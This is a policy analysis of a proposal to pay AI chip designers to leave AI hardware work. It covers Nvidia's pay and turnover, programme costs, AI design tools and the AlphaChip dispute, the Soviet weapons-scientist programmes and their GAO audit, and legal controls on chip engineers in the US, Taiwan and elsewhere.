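The most quoted figure for chip engineers' pay, $670,000 a year, comes from a Business Insider article using data from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their pay. According to Briefly's *Big Tech's 'golden handcuffs' have become 'silicon handcuffs'*, a summary of that article, annual pay for some mid-level Nvidia engineers who received offers in late 2023 has risen from roughly $360,000 to $670,000.

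Nearly all of the increase comes from restricted stock units, which are shares that an employee receives in stages, usually over four years. Suppose an engineer is promised 10,000 shares when the price is $100, for a total of $1 million. If the price triples, the shares are worth $3 million, and an engineer who leaves after two years gives up $1.5 million. Engineers at AMD and Broadcom have also made large gains this way.

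The $670,000 therefore reflects when those engineers joined, not what Nvidia pays a typical designer. Two recruitment-advice sites give lower figures by grade. InterviewPal's *Nvidia Asic Engineer Salaries* covers engineers who design application-specific chips, and Interview Kickstart's *NVIDIA Software Engineer Salary by Level* covers programmers.

| Nvidia grade | Chip engineers, total pay | Software engineers, total pay |
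|---|---|---|
| IC1 (entry level) | $166,250 | $175,000 |
| IC2 | $182,500 | $224,000 |
| IC3 | $267,125 | $309,000 |
| IC4 | $315,000 | $374,000 |
| IC5 | $395,125 | $528,000 |

InterviewPal's range for chip engineers goes up to $510,500 at the sixth job grade. InterviewPal and Interview Kickstart are weak sources, since employees report the figures themselves and both sites sell help with job applications. The salary, stock and bonus that Interview Kickstart lists for an IC5 engineer also add up to $352,000, not the $528,000 it gives as the total. Still, figures from both sites suggest that matching the pay of most designers who joined after the big rise in Nvidia's share price would cost much less than $670,000 a year each.

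Few people leave Nvidia. Its staff turnover was 3.7% in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with a technology industry average of 21.9%, according to NVIDIA. The rate had been 2.5% the year before. At 3.7%, about 1,500 of its 42,000 employees leave in a year. These figures cover all staff, of whom more than 80% have technical jobs. Nvidia's turnover is also low for the chip industry. Fortune (2024) gave its 2023 rate as 2.7% and the semiconductor industry's as 17.7%.

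Broadcom reports voluntary attrition of about 4.1% for 2025. This figure presumably leaves out dismissals, so it isn't the same measure as Nvidia's turnover. About 57% of Broadcom's 33,000 employees work in research and development, but many of them write software. Turnover at AMD is harder to establish. AMD's *Valuing All Voices* puts the company's workforce at more than 45,800 people, many of whom must be fairly new.

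Some engineers leave even when they have a financial reason to stay. Jacopo Pantaleoni joined Nvidia in 2001 and rose to principal engineer, then resigned while the AI boom was raising the value of his shares. The Information reported that he gave up substantial stock after realising that a few very large companies were driving almost the whole AI market. People like him would be cheap to recruit, but he left without being paid to.

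### What the programme would cost

Paying 5,000 designers $670,000 each per year would cost $3.35 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, so it takes in $3.35 billion in a little over three days. The annual cost is slightly more than the $3 billion Broadcom spent on research and development in the quarter to 3 May 2026.

The programme could be much cheaper if designers took other jobs and it only made up the difference in pay. If the new jobs paid $200,000, topping that up to $670,000 would cost $470,000 a person, or $2.35 billion a year for 5,000 people. Topping it up to the $315,000 that InterviewPal gives for an IC4 chip engineer would cost $115,000 a person, or $575 million a year. These amounts would only match designers' previous pay, and many would want more to give up work they enjoy.

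The programme's value for money depends on how many AI chip designers there are, which nobody seems to know. If there are 25,000, the programme removes a fifth of them. Three years at the full price costs about $10 billion and, on the earlier estimate for the recent trend, delays growth in computing power by 3.1 months, so each month of delay costs more than $3 billion. If companies replace the leavers within a year, the delay falls to about one month, but the programme still owes three years of payouts.

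The cost of recruiting designers also depends on timing. Most of the stock that Nvidia promised employees in late 2023 will have vested by late 2027, so leaving will then cost them less, unless Nvidia has since given them large new grants. A fall in the share price would make designers cheaper to recruit too. A programme could prepare its terms in advance and wait for such a fall, though by then AI hardware progress might be slowing down anyway.

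### How employers could outbid it

Chip companies have good reason to respond to a payout programme with raises, and Apple has done something similar to stop staff leaving for rivals. WRAL TechWire, citing Bloomberg, reported that Apple gave selected engineers, including some in silicon design, extra stock worth $50,000 to $180,000. Most got $80,000 to $120,000. The shares vested over four years, so anyone who left early would lose some of them.

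A bidding war can cost employers more than it costs the programme, because employers may have to give raises to designers who wouldn't have left. Suppose that all 25,000 designers are eligible, and their employers can't tell which 5,000 are tempted. Giving everyone another $100,000 a year costs the employers $2.5 billion. The programme can cancel the effect by raising its payout by $100,000 for the 5,000 who leave, which costs $500 million. Employers can narrow this gap by giving raises only to people who threaten to leave, or to the specialists they most need, as Apple seems to have done. But once engineers learn that threats work, more of them will threaten to leave.

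Nvidia could win this contest anyway. It made about $116 billion in after-tax profit in 2025, or roughly $3 million per employee, and its stock awards cost about $150,000 per employee, according to Fortune (2026). Most of that profit comes from designs and software that already exist, so the average per employee doesn't show what Nvidia would lose if one designer left. The sales lost to a late chip are a better guide. Nvidia now sells about $32 billion of products a month. If losing a critical team delayed the next generation by a month, and a tenth of that month's sales went to competitors or never happened, Nvidia would lose $3.2 billion in revenue. It would be worth paying a few hundred specialists several million dollars each to avoid that.

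Smaller companies have less room to respond. Counting stock awards as an expense reduces earnings per share by about 3% at Nvidia but by 14% to 20% at companies including AMD, Broadcom and Marvell, according to an analyst quoted by Fortune. The programme might therefore take most of its recruits from Nvidia's competitors. That would slow the development of some chips, but it would also strengthen Nvidia, the market leader, and leave customers with fewer alternatives if it raised its prices. Higher pay across the industry could also draw more students into chip design.

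### Retraining programmers and beginners

Companies that lost designers would first try to hire others, but the industry already complains that it can't find enough. In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics projected that about 67,000 American semiconductor jobs could be unfilled by 2030. *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure to explain the need for new training. The figure covers every kind of semiconductor job, including factory technicians, so only some of the unfilled jobs would be for designers. The association also represents companies that want governments to pay for training. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (Krupp, Venn and Wehn, 2026) describes a shortage of chip designers in Europe, the United States and China, and declining interest in the subject among students.

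Even in a general shortage, Nvidia could fill its vacancies from companies that make other kinds of chip. It took on 6,000 people in one year, more than the 5,000 in the example, although many of these recruits weren't designers. Existing staff referred more than 40% of new hires, which probably helps Nvidia recruit people who have worked together before.

Programmers are the largest pool of possible recruits. If 1% of the 1.8 million American software developers counted by Chen and colleagues retrained, the United States would gain about 18,000 hardware designers, nearly a quarter of the number it has. Programmers could use high-level synthesis software, which turns a program written in a language such as C++ into RTL. But they would still have to add instructions called pragmas, which specify details such as how many copies of a circuit to build, and choosing them well takes hardware expertise.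 Researchers have trained AI models to predict a design's performance in milliseconds, so that a computer can try many combinations of pragmas, but the predictions often get worse on new kinds of design or after an update to the synthesis software.

Language models can also help complete beginners. Krupp and colleagues gave 18 German high-school students a chat assistant and 90 minutes, including a 15-minute introduction. In eight groups, the students made eight designs that displayed simple pictures or games on a screen, such as a moving car or a tree with falling leaves. All eight passed simulation and were ready for manufacture on a 130-nanometre process. None had more than 126 lines of code, and the assistant started from a template that already handled the connections and screen timing. Two designs were too big for their allotted space, and the students needed an instructor to fix this.

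Mirfasihi and colleagues ran a much longer test, a competition from January to May 2026 in which students made language models write most of the hardware code. Of the 604 participants, 68.7% had never used Verilog. Teams added a component to a small processor, then had to pass four stages on function, speed and power, security, and physical layout. Only 22 of the 108 teams finished. The two winning designs passed all their manufacturing checks, but they were also made for a 130-nanometre process. They were tiny compared with a modern accelerator, with about 2,400 and 6,500 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers build a chip.

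Neither project had a control group working without a language model, so nobody can say how much of the success came from the model and how much from templates, mentors and enthusiasm. But both projects show that beginners can now get started quickly. The competition's dropout rate suggests that the later stages are still hard, and the people a payout programme would remove spend much of their time on those stages.

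### Tests of language models on hardware code

In more controlled tests, a model writes Verilog from a written description of a circuit, and the code is then simulated to check whether it behaves correctly. Nvidia researchers published an early set of such problems, VerilogEval, in 2023. Many of its circuits are short exercises like those given to students.

Nvidia researchers followed it in 2025 with a harder set called Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems. Experienced hardware engineers wrote its several hundred problems, which include debugging and verification as well as new code. The best models at the time solved only about a third of the code-writing problems on the first attempt, and had particular trouble reusing existing code and verifying designs. Models have since improved so much that this score is no longer a good guide to what they can do, but the difference between the two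 sets still shows how misleading good results on textbook circuits can be.

Even a perfect score would leave much of the job untested. A circuit can give the right answers in simulation and still be too slow, too big or too hot. In the high-school project, the tree with falling leaves passed simulation every time, but the students and the assistant needed several rounds of corrections before its code could be turned into gates.

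Verification matters most to this question because it takes the most labour. Chen and colleagues point out that if AI produces designs faster, checking them will take a larger share of the effort. Serious bugs already get through even when the checking software reports 100% coverage, because coverage measures which parts of a design the tests have exercised, not whether the design is correct. A language model can write both a circuit and its tests, but if it has misunderstood the specification, it may make the same mistake in both, and the circuit will pass.

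AI has produced measurable gains in narrower optimisation problems. Chen and colleagues collect several from logic synthesis, the step that turns RTL into gates:

- DRiLLS, which learns by trial and error which optimisations to apply, improved results by an average of 13% on a standard set of test circuits.
- LSOracle, which chooses between two ways of representing each part of a circuit, improved a combined measure of area and delay by 6.87%.
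- INVICTUS improved the same kind of measure by up to 30% and cut running time by a factor of up to 6.3.
- AISYN reduced the area of the gates by up to 69.3%.

The "up to" figures are best cases, and the test circuits may not resemble an accelerator. More importantly, the results measure circuits and computer time, not engineers' time. Smaller circuits make better chips, but they don't show that a company could manage with fewer designers. EDA companies advertise large productivity gains from their AI tools, usually on customers' designs that outsiders can't inspect.

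### The dispute over AlphaChip

The best-known claim that AI can replace expert work in chip design is about Google's AlphaChip, which arranges macros (large blocks such as memories) on the surface of a chip. Good positions keep the wires between blocks short. Google trained the system on earlier layouts by rewarding it for good arrangements. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that it could produce layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those that took human experts months. Google has since used it on several generations of TPU.

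Other researchers had trouble reproducing the advantage. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper and Google's released code, then compared it with alternatives. A commercial tool generally did better, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. The chip design researcher Igor Markov also criticised the *Nature* paper for withholding data and making inadequate comparisons. He worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

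Google's researchers replied that the comparison was unfair. Cheng and colleagues had not trained the system on earlier chips before testing it, although learning from experience was the main idea, and they had used much less computing power. *Nature* investigated the complaints and did not retract the paper. In 2024 it published an addendum with more details of the method.

Google's use of AlphaChip on real TPUs is good evidence that the tool is useful to Google. It is much weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best conventional software, because outsiders can't run both on the same TPU. An independent test with Google's own training data and computing budget would settle most of the argument.

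The dispute has limited relevance to a diversion programme. Arranging macros is one part of physical design, and few of the engineers on a chip project do it full time. Saving a month on macro placement doesn't bring the chip out a month earlier if the verification team is still working. The company might use the time to try more layouts and release a slightly better chip on the original date.

### How much automation would make up for the loss

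If a fifth of designers leave, those who remain can do only 80% of the old work. Suppose verification takes 80 of every 100 units of labour, the upper end of the estimates, and everything else takes 20. An AI tool that doubles the speed of everything except verification cuts the total to 90 units, so the company works at 89% of its old pace. A tool that instead removes a quarter of the verification work cuts the total to 80 units, which returns the company to full speed.

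But a company would probably want that second tool whether or not its designers had left. With its full staff, the tool would have made it 25% faster than before. Losing the designers would therefore still leave it a fifth slower than it could have been, even though customers might see no slowdown compared with the previous year. Tools make up for departures only if the shortage of people leads companies to adopt them sooner or use them more heavily.

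Removing designers would have less effect if AI systems could complete whole pieces of the work without needing more engineers to supervise them. If such systems contributed half of all design effort, removing a fifth of the people would remove only a tenth of the effort. The 2026 student projects were far from that level of autonomy, since people had to guide the models throughout and few teams finished. But those projects are a poor guide to what Nvidia can do with its own data, its best engineers and the newest models. A plan to pay designers to leave for several years would have to allow for each designer mattering less by the end of the contract than at the start.

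## Programmes that paid weapons scientists to do civilian work

The closest precedent for paying chip designers to leave AI hardware, and the one Yudkowsky and Soares cite, began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Western governments paid former Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The programmes tried both to move scientists out of weapons work and to keep them in their own countries.

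The Soviet Union had about 65,000 biological weapons workers, 6,000 chemical weapons workers and 50,000 to 60,000 nuclear experts, according to estimates in *Combating Nuclear Proliferation* (2008), the record of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing. Many lost their jobs or much of their pay. As late as 1999, many Russian scientists earned about $7,000 a year, according to Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999).

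A few Soviet weapons scientists offered their skills abroad. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons laboratory at Obolensk, wrote in a memoir that he was desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts this and reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organisation, emigrated. Most cases are less clear than Domaradskij's. Vyacheslav Danilenko worked for three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute and was later accused of helping Iran. He denies it and says his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

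### How the programmes chose and paid people

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) was founded in Moscow in 1992. Its members were the European Union and twelve countries, seven of them former Soviet republics. It paid for specific civilian projects, as did a sister centre in Kyiv. The US State Department reviewed hundreds of proposals a year with other agencies. It considered the risk that the scientists' knowledge would spread, the quality of the science and whether the results might sell, and it tried to avoid projects that could accidentally help the Russian military. The guideline was that half the scientists on a project should have weapons expertise.

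The US Department of Energy started its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), in 1994. IPP topped up scientists' salaries in the short term and was meant to create private-sector jobs for them in the long term. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal spending for Congress, describes how a typical project worked:

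1. One of the Energy Department's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos, planned a project with a former Soviet institute and an American company. The company had to match the government's contribution in cash, staff time or equipment.
2. The laboratory listed the people who would take part. It noted whether each had worked directly on weapons of mass destruction, had worked on the underlying technology, or had no relevant experience. At least 60% were supposed to have relevant experience from before 1991.
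3. Experts from the laboratories reviewed the proposal, followed by officials from the Energy Department and other agencies.
4. The scientists declared their own weapons experience on a form, and the institute's director and a government ministry certified it.
5. Once the institute had delivered its work and sent its invoices, the ISTC or a similar organisation paid the money into each scientist's personal bank account.

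The projects included landmine detectors, needle-free injectors and an artificial leg for developing countries. Scientists at nine of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed had waited between three months and a year to be paid.

By 2007, the Energy Department had spent about $309 million on IPP and claimed to have supported more than 16,770 people. That comes to about $18,400 a person, but most of the money did not reach them. A 1999 audit found that IPP had spent 63% of its money in the United States, largely at the Energy Department's own laboratories. Congress then limited the laboratories' share to 35%. It also barred payments to people who still worked on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, and to people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction.

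### The 2007 audit

GAO examined 207 projects and found usable payment records for 97 of them. The table shows who received the money. The averages come from dividing GAO's totals, and the third row overlaps with the first two.

| Group | People | Share of people | Total paid | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed weapons experience | 2,981 | 46% | $15.0 million | $5,000 |
| Claimed no weapons experience | 3,472 | 54% | $10.1 million | $2,900 |
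| Born in 1970 or later | 972 | 15% | $3.6 million | $3,700 |
| Everyone | 6,453 | 100% | $25.1 million | $3,900 |

More than half of the people paid had never claimed to have the required weapons experience. In 58 of the 97 projects, fewer than 60% of participants had it.

The Energy Department had little chance of catching this. The Russian government refused to supply scientists' résumés, and some laboratory officials said Russian law made it illegal to ask about their backgrounds. The people paid were also often not on the original list. The department approved 27 participants for a project to find useful biological compounds, but 152 people eventually received money. For a Ukrainian project on straw-fired boilers, the department reviewed the backgrounds of 18 people, but only five of them were among the 24 who were paid.

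People born in 1970 or later were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed, so hardly any of them could have worked on its weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes told GAO that IPP money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Bellona (2008), an environmental group, reported that Congressman John Dingell asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists. Some participating institutes still did military work, including the nuclear centre at Sarov, which has about 24,000 employees and looks after the safety and reliability of Russia's nuclear stockpile. But GAO did not show that anyone recruited with IPP money went on to work on weapons.

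The claims about new jobs were also doubtful. The Energy Department said IPP had helped create 2,790 private-sector jobs, but it relied on unchecked reports from companies and institutes. One company had estimated its number by dividing what it spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office. A Russian institute credited with 350 jobs could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. Another project had supposedly created 510 jobs, but over 400 depended on a separate Energy Department contract, and only about a dozen people still worked on anything related to the project. At least 898 of the 2,790 jobs were part-time, so the scientists who held them could have kept working at a weapons institute as well.

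The programme probably also missed many of the people who mattered most. Dingell told the hearing that Energy Department officials had said the Russians would "never let us anywhere near anyone they really care about". The State Department had listed the 18 institutes where a loss of scientists would be most dangerous, and committee staff found that IPP was funding only three of them.

### The Energy Department's reply

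In a letter that GAO printed with the audit, the Energy Department objected that GAO had chosen the projects it reviewed by judgement rather than at random. GAO had itself said that its findings could not be applied to the whole programme. The 54% figure is therefore good evidence that the checks failed on many projects, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the 16,770 people lacked weapons experience.

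The department also said its records for all projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and that these participants had received most of the money. In GAO's sample, people who declared such experience received 60% of the payments, which supports the second claim. GAO doubted that the department had enough time to analyse all the records properly.

Scientists may understate or overstate their weapons experience when they report it themselves. The department said participants in one project had been instructed not to discuss their weapons work, although GAO found that nothing had stopped them from declaring it on the payment forms. Other scientists had a reason to exaggerate, because a project was more likely to be approved if its staff had worked on weapons.

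The department said that projects sometimes needed younger participants to complete the work and make it commercially attractive, which helped to attract the older weapons scientists. This is a reasonable defence of including a few specialists on a project, but it doesn't address the complaint that institutes were using the money to recruit. The department defended part-time jobs by arguing that the important thing was to tie former weapons scientists to civilian work. That makes much more sense if the aim is to stop them from going to Iran than if it is to stop them from working on weapons.

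At the hearing, Adam Scheinman, the official who defended the programme, accepted that scientists were no longer likely to leave Russia in large numbers. He argued that some risk remained as long as other countries wanted their expertise, and that the programme cost little compared with the government's other nonproliferation work. The Foreign Service Journal (2007) credited Western assistance with helping to secure dangerous materials and facilities in the former Soviet Union, which is different from stopping scientists from selling what they knew.

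It is hard to know how much the payments did to stop scientists from selling their secrets. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reported that few Russian weapons scientists had done so, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Perhaps the payments worked, or perhaps most scientists would never have helped North Korea anyway. GAO's witness quoted an internal Energy Department review that had found no hard evidence that any programme of this kind had prevented "the migration of even a single scientist". This lack of evidence doesn't show that the programmes failed, because there is no record of the jobs that scientists decided not to take.

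### A survey of Russian scientists

For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber asked 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. About 20% said they would. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but grants from Russian sources made no such difference.

The comparison with Russian grants helps to rule out the explanation that good scientists both win more grants and are less tempted by rogue states. If that explained the result, scientists with Russian grants would also have been less willing to work for such states. The result suggests that Western grants offered something Russian ones did not, such as more money, contact with foreign colleagues or the hope of further work with them. But the grants were not assigned at random. Scientists who already felt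 close to the West may have been more likely to apply for Western money, and they would have been reluctant to work in North Korea even without it.

The survey has other limitations. Scientists who told an interviewer they would consider a job in North Korea might never have moved there, and some may have known nothing useful about bombs. Deborah Yarsike Ball also had a possible conflict of interest, because her employer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran some of the IPP projects. The survey is still the best evidence that the programmes influenced scientists' intentions, but it can't show how many transfers of knowledge the programmes prevented.

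Even if most scientists were unwilling to share weapons knowledge, that might not have been enough to stop it spreading. The US National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage, and that the ISTC could not by itself prevent determined espionage. Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed the programme in 1998 on national security grounds.

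### Emergency grants and the decision to stay in science

A private programme provides stronger evidence that money can change what scientists do. Soon after the Soviet Union ended, the financier George Soros funded grants for more than 28,000 of its scientists. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) estimated the grants' effect using the formula that determined eligibility.

Suppose a formula gives every scientist a score and awards a grant to everyone with 10 points or more. Scientists with 30 points are probably much better than those with 2, so comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading. But scientists with 10 points should be very similar to those with 9. If those with 10 publish far more in the following years, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if scientists could not push their own scores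 over the cutoff, and it measures the effect only on people near that cutoff.

Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and made them significantly more likely to stay in science. These effects were long-lasting. Studies of grants in other settings have found negligible effects. Ganguli's explanation for the difference is that extra money has a large effect when funding is very low.

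The Soros grants helped scientists continue work they already wanted to do, so they are evidence about retaining scientists rather than redirecting them. Making a scientist change direction can take much more money, as Myers found with American biomedical researchers. Many recipients of the Soros grants also had almost no other support at the time, whereas a similar grant would mean little to a chip designer with a well-paid job.

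### How the work ended

The programmes lost much of their purpose as Russia's economy recovered, growing by about 6% a year from 1998 to 2006. At 14 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited, officials said that they paid salaries regularly, that funding had increased and that there was little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern. In July 2007, a senior official at the Russian Atomic Energy Agency told GAO that IPP was no longer relevant. By then, many institutes worried more about losing staff to the United States and western Europe, and liked the American money because it helped them keep people.

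The State Department planned to stop regular funding for about 20 institutes a year until 2012, as each became able to support itself. The Energy Department had no such plan, and was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered self-sufficient. The Energy Department's annual budget for scientist programmes had fallen from a peak of $57 million in 2002 to about $30 million in 2008. A related programme, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, had tried to create jobs in the closed cities where the Soviet Union built its bombs. It ended in September 2006 after its agreement with Russia expired. IPP had expanded into Iraq and Libya, which one official said was partly to stay relevant.

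Russia then lost interest in the ISTC. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* reported that Russia had been signalling for more than a year that it would withdraw, and linked the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. Russia left in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

### What carries over to chip designers

Cost is the most obvious difference. The average payment in GAO's sample was $3,900 over the life of a project, more than half a year's pay for many Russian scientists in 1999. Paying 5,000 chip designers $670,000 a year would cost more in five weeks than IPP spent in 13 years, before adjusting for inflation.

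Soviet weapons science was also shrinking independently of the programmes. The Kharkov Institute of Physics and Technology in Ukraine cut its staff from about 6,500 to 2,500 after 1991, while IPP provided no more than 2% of its budget. Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe leading scientists emigrating from Russia during the 1990s and thousands of others leaving science altogether. Few new recruits replaced them, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Soviet institutes often did not replace scientists who left, whereas Nvidia will start looking for a replacement immediately if a designer leaves.

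The precedent fits retired and laid-off chip engineers better than it fits designers with good jobs. The Shenzhen lithography project recruited some people who had recently retired from ASML, and part-time research grants might have kept a few of them at home. The grants would have to be much larger than IPP's to compete with China's signing bonuses. Respect may matter as well as money. An American official told Government Executive that showing professional respect for Russian scientists had an enormous psychological effect. Engineers who feel discarded by their employers might also value interesting work and colleagues who want their advice. A programme like this could help hold back a rival but would do little to slow AI hardware worldwide.

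The audit's lessons about rules carry over more easily. IPP let people keep their old jobs while it paid them for civilian work. Under a chip programme that did the same, a designer could spend one day a week on hearing aids and four at Nvidia, and still count as a success. Payments would have to depend on leaving AI hardware work completely, and someone would have to check this for as long as the payments lasted. The programme should also pay designers rather than their employers. An employer paid to move engineers to civilian products could use the money to hire more engineers, much as the institutes used IPP money to attract young scientists.

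Checking who qualifies might be easier with chip designers. Their contracts, payslips and patents usually show where they have worked, and no government treats that as a state secret. The director of a Soviet institute brought in American money by certifying that his staff were weapons experts. Chip designers' employers would have the opposite incentive. Nvidia would gain nothing by certifying that an engineer was important enough to be paid to leave, and might refuse to help.

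A programme to slow the whole industry could also tolerate more failures than the programmes for Soviet weapons scientists could. If 1% of the Soviet Union's nuclear experts had sold their knowledge, that would have been 500 or 600 people, many more than it takes to start a weapons programme. If 1% of the designers who accepted payouts secretly returned to AI hardware, the programme would keep about 99% of its effect. But a programme meant to keep knowledge from a rival could tolerate few failures, because a single engineer with Liang Mong-song's experience might be enough to help a competitor catch up.

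Political support may be the hardest part of these programmes to copy. Russia accepted them while it could not pay its scientists, then turned against them once it could. The governments of the main chip-designing countries already want more designers, so a programme to divert them would face the kind of opposition the ISTC met near its end from the start.

A programme for chip designers could avoid one of the old programmes' mistakes by measuring its effect. The Energy Department counted the people it paid, but that count could not show what they would have done without the money. A chip programme could score applicants on their experience, make offers only to those above a fixed cut-off, and then compare people just above and just below it, as Ganguli did. After two or three years, the comparison would show how many designers had left AI hardware because of the payouts and how many would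 have left anyway.

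## Legal controls on engineers who cross borders

The programmes for Soviet weapons scientists offered money that people were free to refuse. Governments and companies that want to keep chip engineers away from rivals now rely mainly on law. Nearly all of their rules are a form of retention, so they offer no evidence of how diversion would affect the pace of AI hardware. However, they do show how hard it is to track where engineers go and what they work on, which a diversion programme would also have to do.

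| Control | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How a breach usually comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| US persons rule | Unlicensed help for advanced Chinese fabs | US citizens and residents, US companies | Company audits, tips, intelligence |
| Taiwan's National Security Act | Taking, using or leaking core-technology secrets | Anyone who can get at the secrets | The employer's own monitoring |
| Taiwan's recruitment rules | Chinese companies hiring or trading without permission | The companies and people acting for them | Raids and bank records |
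| South Korea's technology protection law | Leaking or exporting protected technology | Companies and staff who hold it | Employers' reports, intelligence |
| China's travel limits | Going abroad without approval | Selected staff | Checks at the border |
| Non-competes | Joining a competitor for a set time | Employees who signed one | News of the new job |

### American citizens at Chinese fabs

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted what "US persons" may do for advanced chipmaking in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. Without a licence, they may not supply or service equipment and materials for a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, or arrange for someone else to do so. A fab counts as advanced if it makes logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres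 or below, or memory chips beyond certain limits. The restriction depends on who does the work, so it applies even when the equipment contains no American technology. A wilful breach is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule meant. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who all had to consider whether their jobs were still legal. In 2023 the department exempted most people who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese firms. The department does not appear to have repealed the rule since.

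People can escape a rule based on nationality by changing nationality. Gerald Yin founded AMEC, a Chinese maker of chip manufacturing equipment, after a long career in Silicon Valley. AMEC's earlier annual reports listed him as American, but the one for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

The rule also covers manufacturing much more fully than design. It largely doesn't apply to an American who designs accelerators for a Chinese company that owns no fab, although she would need a licence to share controlled American technology. A government would have to write a new rule to keep AI chip designers from working for Chinese employers.

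### Secrets in Taiwan

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to protect trade secrets in "national core critical technologies". These are technologies whose loss to foreigners would significantly damage the island's security, its economy or an industry's competitiveness, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). It is a crime to acquire, use, disclose, copy or conceal such secrets, or to try to. The protected technologies include chipmaking processes more advanced than 14 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026).

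An engineer who accepts a job in China breaks the Act only if she takes or uses protected secrets. Those could include secrets she has memorised, but prosecutors would find that much harder to prove than copying a file.

The heaviest known sentences came in April 2026, in a case that did not involve China. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier to TSMC. He asked former colleagues for confidential details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process to help his new employer win more TSMC orders. He received ten years in prison, and three TSMC engineers received six, three and two years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). The court also fined the Tokyo Electron subsidiary NT$150 million (about $5 million), in the first case against a company under this part of the Act. In July, Taiwan's Supreme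 Court rejected appeals by two former TSMC employees in what appears to be the same case, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

Ten days earlier, prosecutors had brought the Act's first case about taking core technology to China. They say a former TSMC deputy manager copied 21 documents while planning a materials analysis company in China with Ding Xiaohu, a man from Hong Kong whom they describe as a Chinese agent. The manager allegedly wanted to impress Chinese investors and drafted a plan to recruit Taiwanese engineers for the new company. Prosecutors are seeking seven years in prison. TSMC recovered all the documents before any technology changed hands.

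Reports differ on how many people prosecutors charged. Chen (2026) counts four in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, published in the trade publication DIGITIMES. Hsieh and Kao (2026) describe a single defendant in *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China*, a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency. So do the Taipei Times and Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried as *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets*. The correct number is almost certainly one. The figure of four may come from the three suspects and one witness whom the authorities questioned.

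Investigators found the deputy manager partly by luck, while reviewing evidence from a spy case against Ding. The manager said he had persuaded colleagues to email him the files by claiming he was about to change departments, according to the Taiwanese news report *國安首例…中共滲透 吸收台積副理竊密* (UDN). The alleged planning ended in February 2024, and investigators searched his home in May 2026.

### TSMC and Wei-Jen Lo

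Wei-Jen Lo helped bring several of TSMC's manufacturing processes into production, including those for 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre chips. He retired in July 2025 after 21 years and joined Intel in October. TSMC's top lawyer had reminded him of his non-compete at his exit interview. Thubron reports in *TSMC sues former VP for allegedly taking trade secrets to Intel* that TSMC claims he said he would be joining an academic institution.

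TSMC sued Lo in November 2025, citing his employment contract, his non-compete and Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act. The company said there was a "high probability" that he would use its secrets or pass them to Intel, according to TRT World's *TSMC sues former executive over Intel move, cites trade-secret risks*. Prosecutors then searched his homes in Taiwan and seized computers and storage devices, and a court approved the seizure of his shares and property. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that Intel saw no merit in the allegations, according to Thubron's *Former TSMC exec who left for Intel has homes raided, devices seized*.

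The lawsuit and the criminal investigation were both still open in July 2026. Lo is an American citizen who lives in the United States, so Taiwan can summon him and put him on a wanted list, but it can't easily make him appear. Its main leverage is the property he left behind, and a younger engineer who rented a flat and owned no shares would have much less to lose.

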